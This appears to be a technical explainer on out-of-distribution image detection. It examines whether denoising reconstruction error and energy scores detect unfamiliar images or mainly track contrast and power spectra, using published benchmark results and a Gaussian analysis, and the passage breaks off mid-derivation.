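# Do reconstruction error and energy scores detect out-of-distribution images, or do they track image variance?

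## Out-of-distribution detection, image variance and what counts as a confound

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of flagging inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. An image classifier trained only on pictures of animals and vehicles still labels a house number or a chest X-ray, often confidently. A detector scores each incoming image, and if the score passes a threshold, the system sends the image to a person for review or declines to process it. Researchers call images from the training source in-distribution (ID) and images from a different source out-of-distribution (OOD).

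Reconstruction error and energy are two common scores for detecting out-of-distribution images. Reconstruction error measures how badly a network restores an image from a noisy copy. Energy is a single number that should be low for familiar images and high for unfamiliar ones. Both scores also vary with simple properties of the image, such as contrast, and benchmark datasets differ in contrast. A detector may therefore do well on a benchmark by picking up the difference in contrast, which is a much weaker ability than recognising unfamiliar images.

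### The usual experiment

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, defines the detector as a rule that labels an image $x$ OOD if its score $S(x)$ is at least $\lambda$, and ID otherwise. Testing the rule requires two sets of images that the model has never processed, one from the training source and one from elsewhere. In a typical case from *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), the model learns from the training images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the CIFAR-10 test images serve as ID, and the test images of another dataset, SVHN, serve as OOD.

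The same few datasets recur throughout this literature. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs of ten kinds of object, including airplanes, birds, horses and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same format but a hundred classes, such as apples and mountains. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains 32-by-32-pixel crops of house numbers, with a digit in the middle, often parts of neighbouring digits at the edges, and a fairly even wall or plate in the background. CelebA contains portraits of celebrities with the face in a standard position. MNIST, which appears less often here, contains greyscale handwritten digits.

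The standard measure of success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ID image, with ties counted as half. Suppose four ID images score 1, 2, 4 and 6, and three OOD images score 3, 5 and 7. The OOD image scoring 3 is above two ID images, the one scoring 5 is above three, and the one scoring 7 is above all four. The OOD image therefore scores higher in nine of the twelve pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives an AUROC of about 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that OOD images tend to get lower, more normal scores than ID images, which is called score inversion. The AUROC uses only the order of the scores, and it depends on the two test sets as well as on the score being evaluated.

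Many papers also report the false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95, but they disagree on which images are the positives. Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as the positives. In the example above, detecting at least 95% of the OOD images means detecting all three, which puts the threshold at 3 and wrongly flags two of the four ID images, a rate of 50%. The benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), counts ID images as the positives, as does the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025). Under that convention, the detector must accept all four ID images, and it also accepts two of the three OOD images, a rate of 67%. The AUROC is the same under both conventions, as long as the direction of the score is reversed along with the labels.

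### New classes, new appearance, near and far

An image can be unfamiliar because it shows something new or because it looks different. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, define semantic shift as the appearance of classes absent from the training data. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images $P(x)$ changes while the relation of label to image, $P(y|x)$, stays fixed. An image of a bicycle is an example of semantic shift for a classifier that has no bicycle class. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives night-time driving as an example of covariate shift, and treats the two shifts as separate axes along which a test set can move.

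Most benchmark pairs differ in both classes and appearance. SVHN, for example, contains digits, which are not among CIFAR-10's classes, and its images are smoother and have less contrast. To isolate the change in classes, Yang and colleagues assembled 31,807 images from 637 new classes in ImageNet-21K, the large photo collection that is also the source of the standard ImageNet-1K training set. Because both sets were collected the same way, they differ less in appearance.

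Near-OOD and far-OOD describe how closely the OOD images resemble the training images. According to *COOkeD* (2025), near-OOD sets differ from the ID set only in their classes, while far-OOD sets also differ markedly in appearance. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues put CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of 200 kinds of object) in the near group, and MNIST, SVHN, a set of textures and a set of scenes in the far group. They note that the far sets are easier to detect because they differ in "low-level statistics" as well as in meaning. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results consistent with this. Its detector, which uses a model that links images with text, reaches an AUROC of 0.918 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 1.000 against MNIST.

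The ranking of far-OOD images as easier to detect than near-OOD ones is less solid than it looks. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sort OOD sets by how hard they are to detect, so the far-OOD sets are easier by definition. They class the nature-photo set iNaturalist as far, while the survey of CLIP-like models classes it as near. *AOE* (2026) reports that, with CIFAR-100 as the ID set, a simple baseline, the classifier's confidence in its top class, scores higher on near-OOD (0.803) than on far-OOD (0.778). Detectability can also depend on an incidental property such as colour. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied a classifier of skin lesions, which are reddish, and found that one common detector had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink marks on the skin than for black ones. Anthony, Liang and colleagues also recoloured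 another kind of artefact, the colour charts in some photographs, to check that the effect did not come from other differences between the images.

### Four statistics of an image

Pixel values here run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). The mean of an image is its average pixel value, in effect its brightness. Its variance is the average squared distance of its pixel values from that mean, which measures contrast. A uniform grey image has variance 0, and an image that is half black and half white has the maximum variance, 0.25.

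An image's variance does not depend on how its pixels are arranged. A picture with a black left half and a white right half has the same variance as a fine black-and-white checkerboard. The power spectrum distinguishes them. It splits an image into waves of different spatial frequency and shows how much of the variance each frequency carries, so the power at all frequencies except zero adds up to the variance. Most of the variance is in coarse, low-frequency waves for the half-and-half picture and in fine waves for the checkerboard. In photographs, the variance is typically concentrated in coarse waves.

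Image complexity is the number of bits a general-purpose compressor, such as PNG, needs to store the picture. Both of the patterns just described compress to almost nothing. Random black and white static has practically the same variance but barely compresses, because each pixel needs about one bit whatever its neighbours are. High contrast and high complexity often occur together in photographs, but neither implies the other.

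Some researchers define the two kinds of shift in terms of these statistics. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) defines semantic shift as a change in the coarse frequencies, and covariate shift as a change in the fine frequencies given the coarse ones. A plain loss of contrast does not fit these definitions well, because it reduces both coarse and fine detail while leaving every object in place.

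### Why published variances mislead

Published figures for a dataset's variance usually pool all pixels of all images, and the pooled number mixes contrast with something else. Take $N$ images of $D$ pixels each. Let image $i$ have mean $m_i$ and variance $v_i$, and let $m$ be the mean of the whole dataset. The distance of pixel $x_{ij}$ from $m$ splits into two parts, $(x_{ij}-m_i)+(m_i-m)$. Squaring this and averaging over all pixels produces a cross term, which vanishes because the deviations $x_{ij}-m_i$ sum to zero within each image. What remains is

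$$\frac{1}{ND}\sum_{i,j}(x_{ij}-m)^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i v_i+\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (m_i-m)^2 .$$

Pooled variance equals the average within-image variance plus the variance of the image means. Two blank cards, one at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, have a pooled variance of 0.09 even though neither has any contrast. Two checkerboards that alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 have the same pooled variance, but it comes entirely from contrast within each image.

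The difference matters for real datasets. Under a script that the GitHub user weiaicunzai (2018) posted as *compute cifar100 mean and std*, a commenter lists these pooled figures for the training images:

| Dataset | Channel means (red, green, blue) | Pooled standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4914, 0.4822, 0.4465 | 0.2470, 0.2435, 0.2616 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5071, 0.4865, 0.4409 | 0.2673, 0.2564, 0.2762 |
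| SVHN | 0.4377, 0.4438, 0.4728 | 0.1980, 0.2010, 0.1970 |

A second set of standard deviations for CIFAR-10 circulates: 0.2023, 0.1994 and 0.2010. Users on the model-sharing site Hugging Face recomputed the pooled values and called this set wrong. A better explanation, from a GitHub comment that Lightrun reposted, is that the two calculations measure different things. The smaller numbers are the standard deviations within each image, averaged over images.

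The two sets of standard deviations allow a rough split of CIFAR-10's variance into within-image and between-image parts. In the red channel, the pooled variance is 0.2470², or 0.0610. The average within-image variance is at least 0.2023², or 0.0409, because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. Differences in brightness between images therefore make up at most a third of the pooled variance. Comparing CIFAR-10's 0.2023 with SVHN's 0.1980 would make the datasets appear to have nearly equal contrast, but the first is a within-image figure and the second is pooled.

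*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) is often quoted for describing SVHN as having "roughly same mean, smaller variance" than CIFAR-10. It uses yet another measure, the variance across images at each pixel position, summed over all 1,024 positions. In the first colour channel, this gives 49.6 for SVHN and 61.9 for CIFAR-10, or 0.048 and 0.060 per pixel. The SVHN value is higher than the pooled 0.039 from the table, which cannot happen within one set of images, so the two calculations must use different images, probably the test and training splits. A variance quoted for SVHN is hard to use unless its author says which split and which kind of variance it refers to.

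### The two scores in outline

A denoiser is a network that learns to recover a clean image from a copy with added Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel by an independent random amount. Diffusion models generate images by running a denoiser many times. Reconstruction error is the distance, usually mean squared error, between a test image and what the denoiser recovers from a noisy copy of it. Since the denoiser is trained only on ID images, the error should be larger on other images. But Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) point out in *DUO* that a low error shows only that an image is easy to denoise. Their denoiser for CelebA faces produced plausible restorations of SVHN house numbers, and the errors on the two datasets overlapped heavily.

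Energies come in two forms. A density energy is the negative logarithm of the probability density that a generative model assigns to an image, up to a constant. *Learning normalized image densities* (2025) shows that a network can learn one through a denoising task. A logit energy is computed from an ordinary classifier's raw outputs. In both cases, the model is expected to give higher energies to "atypical observations", as *Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* (2026) puts it. However, *EigenScore* (2025) warns that the likelihoods of diffusion models often reflect low-level statistics rather than what the picture shows.

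### When variance is a confound

A confound is a property that differs between the ID and OOD test sets and also affects the score by itself. If a score rises with variance but both test sets have the same distribution of variance, the dependence adds noise but cannot separate the sets. A difference in variance between the sets is harmless if the score does not depend on variance.

A detector that flags low-contrast images, regardless of its training data, might separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN well. It would also accept a CelebA portrait with ordinary contrast and flag a CIFAR-10 ship in fog. Its AUROC on the first pair would be genuine, but would not show that it detects unfamiliar images in general. A confound can also lower a detector's AUROC. Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned a higher likelihood to SVHN than to their own training data, and that greying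 the images of either dataset raised the likelihood further.

A score should be judged by how much of its AUROC remains when the ID and OOD images have equal variance and, more strictly, equal power spectra and equal complexity. Yang and colleagues ran seven common classifier-based detectors on untrained networks with random weights. The detectors still flagged blurred photographs as OOD and rated noisy ones as ID, but performed near chance on the new classes of ImageNet-OOD. Because the networks had no training data, the separation of blurred and noisy photographs can only have come from the images and the architecture. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that a simple probabilistic model of low-level feature statistics detects covariate shift almost perfectly. Neither result settles how much reconstruction error or density energies depend on such image properties,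 so both need their own tests.

Sometimes a detector should respond to variance. A camera with a fogged lens or a failing sensor produces washed-out pictures, and the operator wants to know about the fault whatever the pictures show. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call this sensory anomaly detection, where the objects stay the same but their surface appearance changes. Industrial inspection is a main use. A score that tracks variance is useful there, although computing the variance directly would take less computation and is an obvious baseline. In a detector for new classes, tracking variance is an error, since Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as a dog and hence as ID. An OOD flag alone does not distinguish the two situations. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats every corruption and every dataset as a separate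 family of OOD images, on the ground that their risks and remedies differ.

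## How denoising reconstruction scores are computed and how well they do

Before diffusion models, reconstruction scores used an autoencoder, a network whose first half compresses an image into a short list of numbers and whose second half rebuilds the image from that list. The length of the list is the bottleneck. Training rewards accurate copies of ID images only, so the network should keep the features that vary among those images and drop the rest. An unfamiliar image depends on features that the network drops, so its reconstruction error should be high.

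In early tests, autoencoders reconstructed some OOD digits with less error than many images of the digit they were trained on, although a person could easily tell the digits apart. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, trained each autoencoder on a single MNIST digit and treated the other nine as OOD. At the bottleneck sizes highlighted in the paper, the AUROC was 0.999 for the network trained on ones but 0.778 for the network trained on eights. This is likely because a one is a single stroke, so almost any other digit is harder to reconstruct, while a network that can reconstruct an eight can reconstruct most of the curves in the other digits. Larger bottlenecks made detection worse, because a network with a large enough bottleneck can reconstruct any image. For the digit two, the AUROC fell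 from 0.900 with four numbers in the bottleneck to 0.652 with 798.

The failure is much larger on colour images. In *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) report an AUROC of 0.032 for an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN. When the autoencoder is trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, the AUROC is 0.994. They observe that autoencoders do well when the training images have simpler textures than the OOD images, and badly in the opposite case.

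The sum of the two AUROCs gives a rough check on how much the training data matter. If a score depended only on the image, swapping ID and OOD would turn an AUROC of $a$ into $1-a$, because the same pairs of images would count in the opposite order, and the sum would be 1. A perfect detector would have a sum of 2. The autoencoder's sum is 1.026, so on this pair of datasets it ranks images almost as a fixed image property would. A sum well above 1 shows that the training data affect the ranking, but the model may have learned only the training set's usual contrast.

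### Denoising once

A denoiser replaces the fixed bottleneck with noise. The simplest score for an image $x$ with $D$ pixel values takes four steps:

1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$ and add Gaussian noise of that strength to the image.
2. Run the denoiser $f$ once on the noisy copy.
3. Compute the mean squared difference between the output and the original, clean image.
4. Repeat with $K$ fresh draws of noise $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_K$ and average.

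$$S_\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{D}\,\bigl\lVert f(x+\sigma\varepsilon_k,\sigma)-x\bigr\rVert^2$$

Le Bellier and Audebert call this one-step denoising in *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models* (2024). It requires $K$ passes through the network per image.

Averaging over more draws makes an image's score more stable but does not remove systematic bias. If smooth images have a lower expected error, averaging over a thousand draws only estimates that lower error more precisely.

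The noise level determines how much of the image the denoiser has to fill in. At $\sigma=0.01$, a network that returned its input unchanged would have an error of only 0.0001, so the score tests little beyond the finest detail. Very strong noise leaves hardly anything of the image. A denoiser trained on squared error returns the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy copy, and this average becomes blurrier as the noise grows. Javid and colleagues show, for a simple model of the data, that the output approaches the mean training image regardless of the input. In that limit, the score measures only the image's distance from that mean.

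### DDPM-OOD: many noise levels and two distances

Graham and colleagues designed their detector, DDPM-OOD, to avoid choosing a single noise level. The name comes from the denoising diffusion probabilistic model, the standard type of diffusion model, which divides the path from clean image to pure noise into 1,000 levels. The procedure in their main experiments is as follows:

1. Noise the test image to 100 evenly spaced levels, from faint noise to almost pure noise.
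2. From each noisy copy, run the model's sequence of denoising steps all the way down to a clean image. Where a single pass returns a blurry average, the full sequence settles on one sharp picture.
3. Compare each restoration with the original in two ways: by mean squared error, and by LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which measures the distance between the internal features that a ready-made image-recognition network computes for the two pictures.
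4. Standardise each of the 200 measurements and average them.

Standardising means replacing a measurement $e$ with $z=(e-\mu)/s$, where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same measurement on held-out ID images. This puts all the measurements on a common scale, so that restorations from heavy noise, which have the largest raw errors, do not dominate the average. Standardising does not correct an inverted score, because it leaves each measurement's ranking of the images, and hence its AUROC, unchanged. An unusually low error still counts as a sign that the image is normal.

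In the example restorations from a model trained on SVHN, house numbers stayed recognisable up to about noise level 500 or 600. Images from other sources began to drift from the original after level 100 and looked almost nothing like it by level 400. Above roughly level 700, the model was in effect generating new pictures. Graham and colleagues still keep the high levels because removing them did not improve the average result. Most of the 100 starting points are redundant, since using only 25 lowered AUROC by 0.006 on average and using only 13 lowered it by 0.015.

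### LMD: masking and inpainting

*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduces LMD (Lift, Map, Detect), which removes part of the image instead of covering all of it with noise. LMD divides the image into an 8-by-8 checkerboard, deletes half of the squares and has the diffusion model fill them in, starting from pure noise. After every denoising step, LMD overwrites the undeleted squares with the original image, noised to the current level, so that the new content has to fit its surroundings. The score is the LPIPS distance between the original and the completed image.

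Mask size has the same role in LMD as noise level has in DDPM-OOD. If the mask is too small, every image is reconstructed almost unchanged. If it covers the whole image, the result doesn't depend on the input, and even an ID image may turn into a quite different ID image. The checkerboard mask leaves some context next to every deleted square. LMD repeats the procedure ten times and swaps the deleted and kept squares each time, so two attempts are enough to test every region. It then takes the median of the ten distances, because the model occasionally fills in an ID image badly or an OOD image well by chance. In preliminary experiments, Liu and colleagues found that the median worked better than the mean.

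Using LPIPS instead of squared error has a large effect on both methods, and which is better depends on the kind of anomaly. Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim (2024), in *Enhancing Reconstruction-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Brain MRI*, pasted uniform discs into brain scans and compared several distances for an autoencoder. LPIPS and a measure of local contrast detected the discs best. Sensitivity to contrast helped in this test because a uniform disc has no contrast.

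### Results on twelve dataset pairs

Javid and colleagues compared thirteen detectors on four datasets, treating each dataset in turn as ID and the other three as OOD. DDPM-OOD had the third-highest average AUROC and LMD the seventh. Their own detector, DUO, which combines reconstruction error with a second signal, had the highest, at 0.897.

| ID | OOD | DDPM-OOD | LMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.922 | 0.886 |
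| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.928 | 0.848 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.992 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.601 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.821 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.642 | 0.834 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.462 | 0.569 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.870 | 0.748 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.595 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.963 | 0.780 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.972 | 0.749 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.872 |
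| **Average** | | **0.817** | **0.771** |

DDPM-OOD does much better on pairs that include SVHN, a dataset of smooth, low-contrast images of house numbers. It averages 0.956 on those six pairs, which make up half of the benchmark, and 0.678 on the other six. On the four of these other pairs that use CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the training set, it averages 0.555, little better than guessing. LMD is more even, averaging 0.820 with SVHN and 0.722 without.

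The two CIFAR datasets, a near-OOD pair, are the hardest test. DDPM-OOD has an AUROC of 0.618 with CIFAR-10 as ID and 0.462 with CIFAR-100 as ID. The two values would sum to 1 if the model ranked the images identically whichever dataset it was trained on. They sum to 1.080, so the ranking hardly depends on the training set. The tests use 500 images from each dataset, so the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.018. The 0.462 is therefore slightly below chance, and the 0.496 against CelebA is indistinguishable from chance.

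The problem persists with larger images. Liu and colleagues report 0.991 for LMD on CelebA portraits against ImageNet photographs at 256 by 256 pixels, using a model trained on a different set of faces and tested on 100 images from each dataset. At the same resolution, Javid and colleagues tested LMD with human faces as ID and obtained only 0.485 against animal faces and 0.552 against microscope images.

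Both methods are slow. Javid and colleagues count 350 network evaluations per image for DDPM-OOD and 10,000 for LMD, which took 3.6 and 191 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. The original DDPM-OOD uses 100 starting points and needs 5,050 evaluations, so Javid and colleagues evidently used a lighter setting. This may partly explain why their AUROCs for DDPM-OOD are lower than the original ones on five of the six pairs that both papers tested, and equal on the sixth. Both methods also need a diffusion model trained on the ID data. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, point out that this model needs retraining whenever those data change. Their alternative, DiffPath, drops reconstruction and measures the path from an image to noise, using one pretrained model for all datasets. Its AUROC averages 0.784 on the twelve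 pairs, with ten evaluations per image.

### Two opposite results on CIFAR-10 against SVHN

DDPM-OOD reaches 0.944 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. In the same paper, Javid and colleagues tested plain denoising error on that pair and obtained 0.148, a strong inversion. Both scores measure how badly a denoiser trained on CIFAR-10 restores an image. The protocols differ in several ways, and the two papers' experiments isolate only some of them.

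| Setting | Plain denoising error | DDPM-OOD | Tested separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise levels | Five mild ones, 10 to 150 of 1,000 | Spread over the whole range | Partly |
| Denoising | One pass | Many steps | No |
| Distance | Squared error | Squared error and LPIPS | Yes |
| Standardisation | On ID images | On ID images | Same in both |

The difference comes from the perceptual distance, LPIPS. Graham and colleagues ran DDPM-OOD with each distance alone and left everything else unchanged. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, DDPM-OOD scored 0.402 with squared error alone, 0.985 with LPIPS alone and 0.979 with both, so without LPIPS it is inverted too. Both protocols use standardisation, so that does not explain the difference.

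The range of noise levels seems to matter little on this pair. A variant that restored images only from level 250 and used squared error scored 0.378, close to the 0.402 from all 100 levels. Neither paper explains the gap between about 0.4 and 0.148. Milder noise, the single pass and differences between the networks could all contribute, but nobody has varied them one at a time.

LPIPS does not make the score reliable in general. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, LPIPS alone performs at chance (0.505), while squared error reaches 0.703. DDPM-OOD, which includes LPIPS in its standard form, scores only 0.208 when trained on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet photographs and tested against SVHN. LMD reaches 0.901 on that pair but 0.486 against a set of textures. A result for "reconstruction error" therefore means little unless the author names the distance used.

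Some of the evidence from Graham and colleagues favours denoising scores. They also used flipped copies of the ID images as OOD sets, which keeps each image's variance and its balance of coarse and fine detail the same. DDPM-OOD separated upside-down CelebA faces from upright ones with an AUROC of 0.933, or 0.865 with squared error alone, while the plain autoencoder scored 0.532. A difference in contrast cannot explain the denoiser's result, so the model must have learned something about how faces are laid out. For upside-down CIFAR-10 images, whose layout varies much more, the AUROC was only 0.632. For left-right mirrored faces it was 0.503, close to chance, as it should be when the flipped images are still ordinary faces.

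### Clouds and floods in satellite images

Le Bellier and Audebert applied the one-step score to satellite images, where an operator might want to detect clouds, faulty sensors or natural disasters. In their first test, they scored new images with a diffusion model trained on 8,000 cloud-free ones and counted images with more than 10% cloud cover as OOD. Their baseline was average image brightness, which requires no model.

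Brightness had the highest AUROC, 0.883, compared with 0.851 for denoising with squared error and 0.843 with LPIPS. It also tracked the amount of cloud more closely. But when both detectors accepted 95% of the clear pictures, the denoiser let through 29% of the cloudy ones, while brightness let through 42%. Le Bellier and Audebert conclude that denoising scores should be useful where no simple baseline exists. However, clouds are bright, and the experiment does not show how much of the denoising error reflects brightness, so an AUROC of 0.851 is not by itself good evidence that the model has learned what clear ground looks like.

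The harder test used images of Germany and Louisiana from before and after floods. The models learned only from the pre-flood images. One task was to tell pre-flood images from post-flood ones, and the other was to tell images with visibly flooded roads or buildings from the rest. Le Bellier and Audebert compared the one-step score with their own method, ODEED, which follows a deterministic path from the image towards noise and back, so no random noise enters the score.

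| Score | Before/after, Germany | Before/after, Louisiana | Flooded or not, Germany | Flooded or not, Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, squared error | 0.288 | 0.422 | 0.685 | 0.734 |
| One step, LPIPS | 0.745 | 0.909 | 0.605 | 0.768 |
| ODEED, squared error | 0.656 | 0.690 | 0.836 | 0.869 |
| ODEED, LPIPS | 0.879 | 0.945 | 0.753 | 0.641 |

As with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the one-step score is inverted with squared error but not with LPIPS, here on the before/after task in both regions. For ODEED, LPIPS is better on the before/after task and squared error is better at finding flooded areas. Le Bellier and Audebert suggest that pictures from before and after the flood differ in overall appearance, whereas flooding changes only part of a scene. The best noise level also depended on the task and the distance, and they tuned it on held-out data, which a user without examples of the anomaly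 could not do.

They also scored German pictures with the Louisiana model and Louisiana pictures with the German model. On the before/after task with LPIPS, the AUROC barely changed. The one-step score went from 0.745 to 0.768 in Germany and from 0.909 to 0.875 in Louisiana, and ODEED went from 0.945 to 0.946 in Louisiana. Le Bellier and Audebert consider this promising for regions where conditions change. But a score that ranks pictures in nearly the same way whichever region the model was trained on may be tracking a property of the pictures themselves. Both models also learned what unflooded land generally looks like, which could equally explain the result. Detecting flooded areas depended more on the training region. With LPIPS, ODEED fell from 0.753 to 0.458 in Germany when it used the Louisiana model.

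## Why reconstruction error depends on image variance

A denoiser that minimises squared error pulls every noisy pixel towards the training average. This removes noise but also reduces the image's contrast, and high-contrast images lose more than faint ones. Reconstruction error therefore depends on image variance even for an optimal denoiser.

### A single pixel

Suppose that ID pixels are independent and follow a normal distribution with variance $s^2$. Let $x$ be the distance of a pixel from the training mean, so that $x=0$ is average grey. Noise of variance $b^2$ turns $x$ into $y=x+b\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and variance 1. For such data, the denoiser with the smallest mean squared error multiplies its input by a constant:

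$$f(y)=Jy,\qquad J=\frac{s^2}{s^2+b^2}.$$

This is the simplest case of the Wiener filter from signal processing. *Spectral Analysis of Diffusion Models with Application to Schedule Design* (2025) proves the general result that the best denoiser for any Gaussian data is linear.

The difference between the clean pixel and its restoration is $x-J(x+b\varepsilon)=(1-J)x-Jb\varepsilon$. Squaring this and averaging over the noise removes the cross term, because $\varepsilon$ averages to zero. The expected error is

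$$(1-J)^2x^2+J^2b^2 .$$

The term $(1-J)^2x^2$ comes from the part of the image that the denoiser removes along with the noise. The term $J^2b^2$ comes from the noise that remains, and it is the same for every image. Since $J$ depends only on the training data and the noise level, the test pixel affects the score only through $x^2$.

With $s^2=b^2=1$, the factor $J$ is 0.5 and the expected error is $0.25x^2+0.25$. Averaging over three sets of test images gives:

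| Test images | Variance | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| OOD, low contrast | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| ID | 1 | 0.50 |
| OOD, high contrast | 4 | 1.25 |

The low-contrast OOD images have a lower error than the ID images, even though this denoiser is the best possible for the ID images. A uniform image of average grey has the lowest error, 0.25. A detector based on this score therefore accepts low-contrast images and flags high-contrast ones, regardless of their content.

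If each image were a single pixel, the AUROC would be 0.295 for the low-contrast set and 0.705 for the high-contrast set. As the number of independent pixels grows, each image's average error gets closer to the value in the table, so even a modest difference in contrast can bring the AUROC close to 0 (an almost perfect inversion) for the low-contrast set and close to 1 for the high-contrast set.

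The error also depends on brightness. The average of $x^2$ over an image's pixels equals the image's variance plus the squared difference between its mean and the training mean. An all-white image therefore has a high error even though it has no contrast, which may partly explain why the denoiser detected clouds in satellite images.

### Coarse and fine detail

Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so a good denoiser also uses a pixel's neighbours. The calculation still works if we describe each image by the strengths of a fixed set of patterns, or directions, instead of by its pixels. We choose the patterns so that their strengths are uncorrelated across the ID images. If the ID images have the same statistics at every position, these patterns are waves, and the variances of their strengths form the average power spectrum. The best linear denoiser then applies one filter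 across the whole image, as *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) points out.

Each direction now behaves like the single pixel. Where the ID images have variance $L_k$, the denoiser multiplies its input by $L_k/(L_k+b^2)$. According to *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025), the noise variance works as a threshold: the denoiser keeps directions with much more variance than the noise and removes directions with much less. If $x_k$ is the strength of pattern $k$ in the test image, the expected error is

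$$\sum_k\left(\frac{b^2}{L_k+b^2}\right)^2x_k^2+\text{constant}.$$

A direction in which ID images vary a lot gets a small weight, and one in which they hardly vary gets a weight near 1, so in photographs, fine detail gets much more weight than coarse detail.

In this example, the coarse direction has ID variance 1.5, the fine direction has ID variance 0.5, and the noise has variance 0.5. The weights are $(0.5/2)^2=0.0625$ for the coarse direction and $(0.5/1)^2=0.25$ for the fine direction. The table leaves out the constant, which is the same in all three rows.

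| Images | Coarse variance | Fine variance | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.219 |
| OOD, variances swapped | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.406 |
| OOD, smoother | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.144 |

All three sets have a total variance of 2, but their errors differ, so error still depends on the spectrum when total variance is equal. Even with 50% more total variance, the smoother images would have a lower error than the ID images.

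Javid and colleagues analyse the Gaussian case for any number of directions. OOD images always have a lower average error than ID images if they have no more variance in any direction and less in at least one. Assigning the ID images' variances to different directions, as in the swapped example, never lowers the average error, because the error is smallest when the largest variances have the smallest weights, as they already do in the ID images.

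The noise level determines how much weight each part of the spectrum has in the reconstruction error. In the example, a unit of fine detail adds 7.9 times as much error as a unit of coarse detail when the noise variance is 0.05, but only 1.4 times as much when it is 5. The score therefore mostly measures fine detail when the noise is mild, but under heavy noise all weights approach 1 and the score depends mainly on total variance.

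The heavy-noise limit does not require Gaussian data. Javid and colleagues prove, for ID data that follow any finite mixture of Gaussians, that the OOD-minus-ID gap in average error approaches

$$(\text{total OOD variance})-(\text{total ID variance})+\lVert\mu_{\text{OOD}}-\mu_{\text{ID}}\rVert^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean image of each set. Total variance here means the variance across images at each pixel position, summed over positions. The figures from Nalisnick and colleagues put it 12.3 higher for CIFAR-10 than for SVHN in the first colour channel. The average red values of the two datasets differ by 0.054, which adds about 3 if the difference is the same at all 1,024 positions. The predicted gap is then about −9, so a CIFAR-10 denoiser should restore SVHN images with the lower average error under heavy noise. This is a rough estimate, because the figures come from different splits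 of the data.

Restoring the image in many steps, as DDPM-OOD does, would not avoid the problem in this limit. It would produce a random ID image unrelated to the test image. The average squared distance from a test image to a random ID image is its squared distance to the mean ID image plus a constant, so the ranking of test images by average squared error would stay the same.

### Ease of denoising against mismatch

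Photographs are not Gaussian, but Javid and colleagues also derive an identity that holds for any two kinds of image. It compares two denoisers, the best one for ID images, $f_{\text{ID}}$, and the best one for OOD images, $f_{\text{OOD}}$. Let $R_{\text{ID}}$ and $R_{\text{OOD}}$ be the average errors of these denoisers on their own kind of image. A small $R$ means that the images are easy to denoise. The proof takes four steps:

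1. On ID images, the average error of $f_{\text{ID}}$ is $R_{\text{ID}}$ by definition.
2. On an OOD image $x$ with noisy copy $y$, split the difference $x-f_{\text{ID}}(y)$ into $x-f_{\text{OOD}}(y)$ and $f_{\text{OOD}}(y)-f_{\text{ID}}(y)$.
3. Hold $y$ fixed, and average the squared difference over all OOD images that could have produced it. Because $f_{\text{OOD}}(y)$ is the mean of those images, $x-f_{\text{OOD}}(y)$ averages to zero and the cross term vanishes.
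4. Averaging over $y$ gives an OOD error of $R_{\text{OOD}}+M$, where $M$ is the mean squared difference between the outputs of the two denoisers on noisy OOD images. Subtract $R_{\text{ID}}$.

The result is

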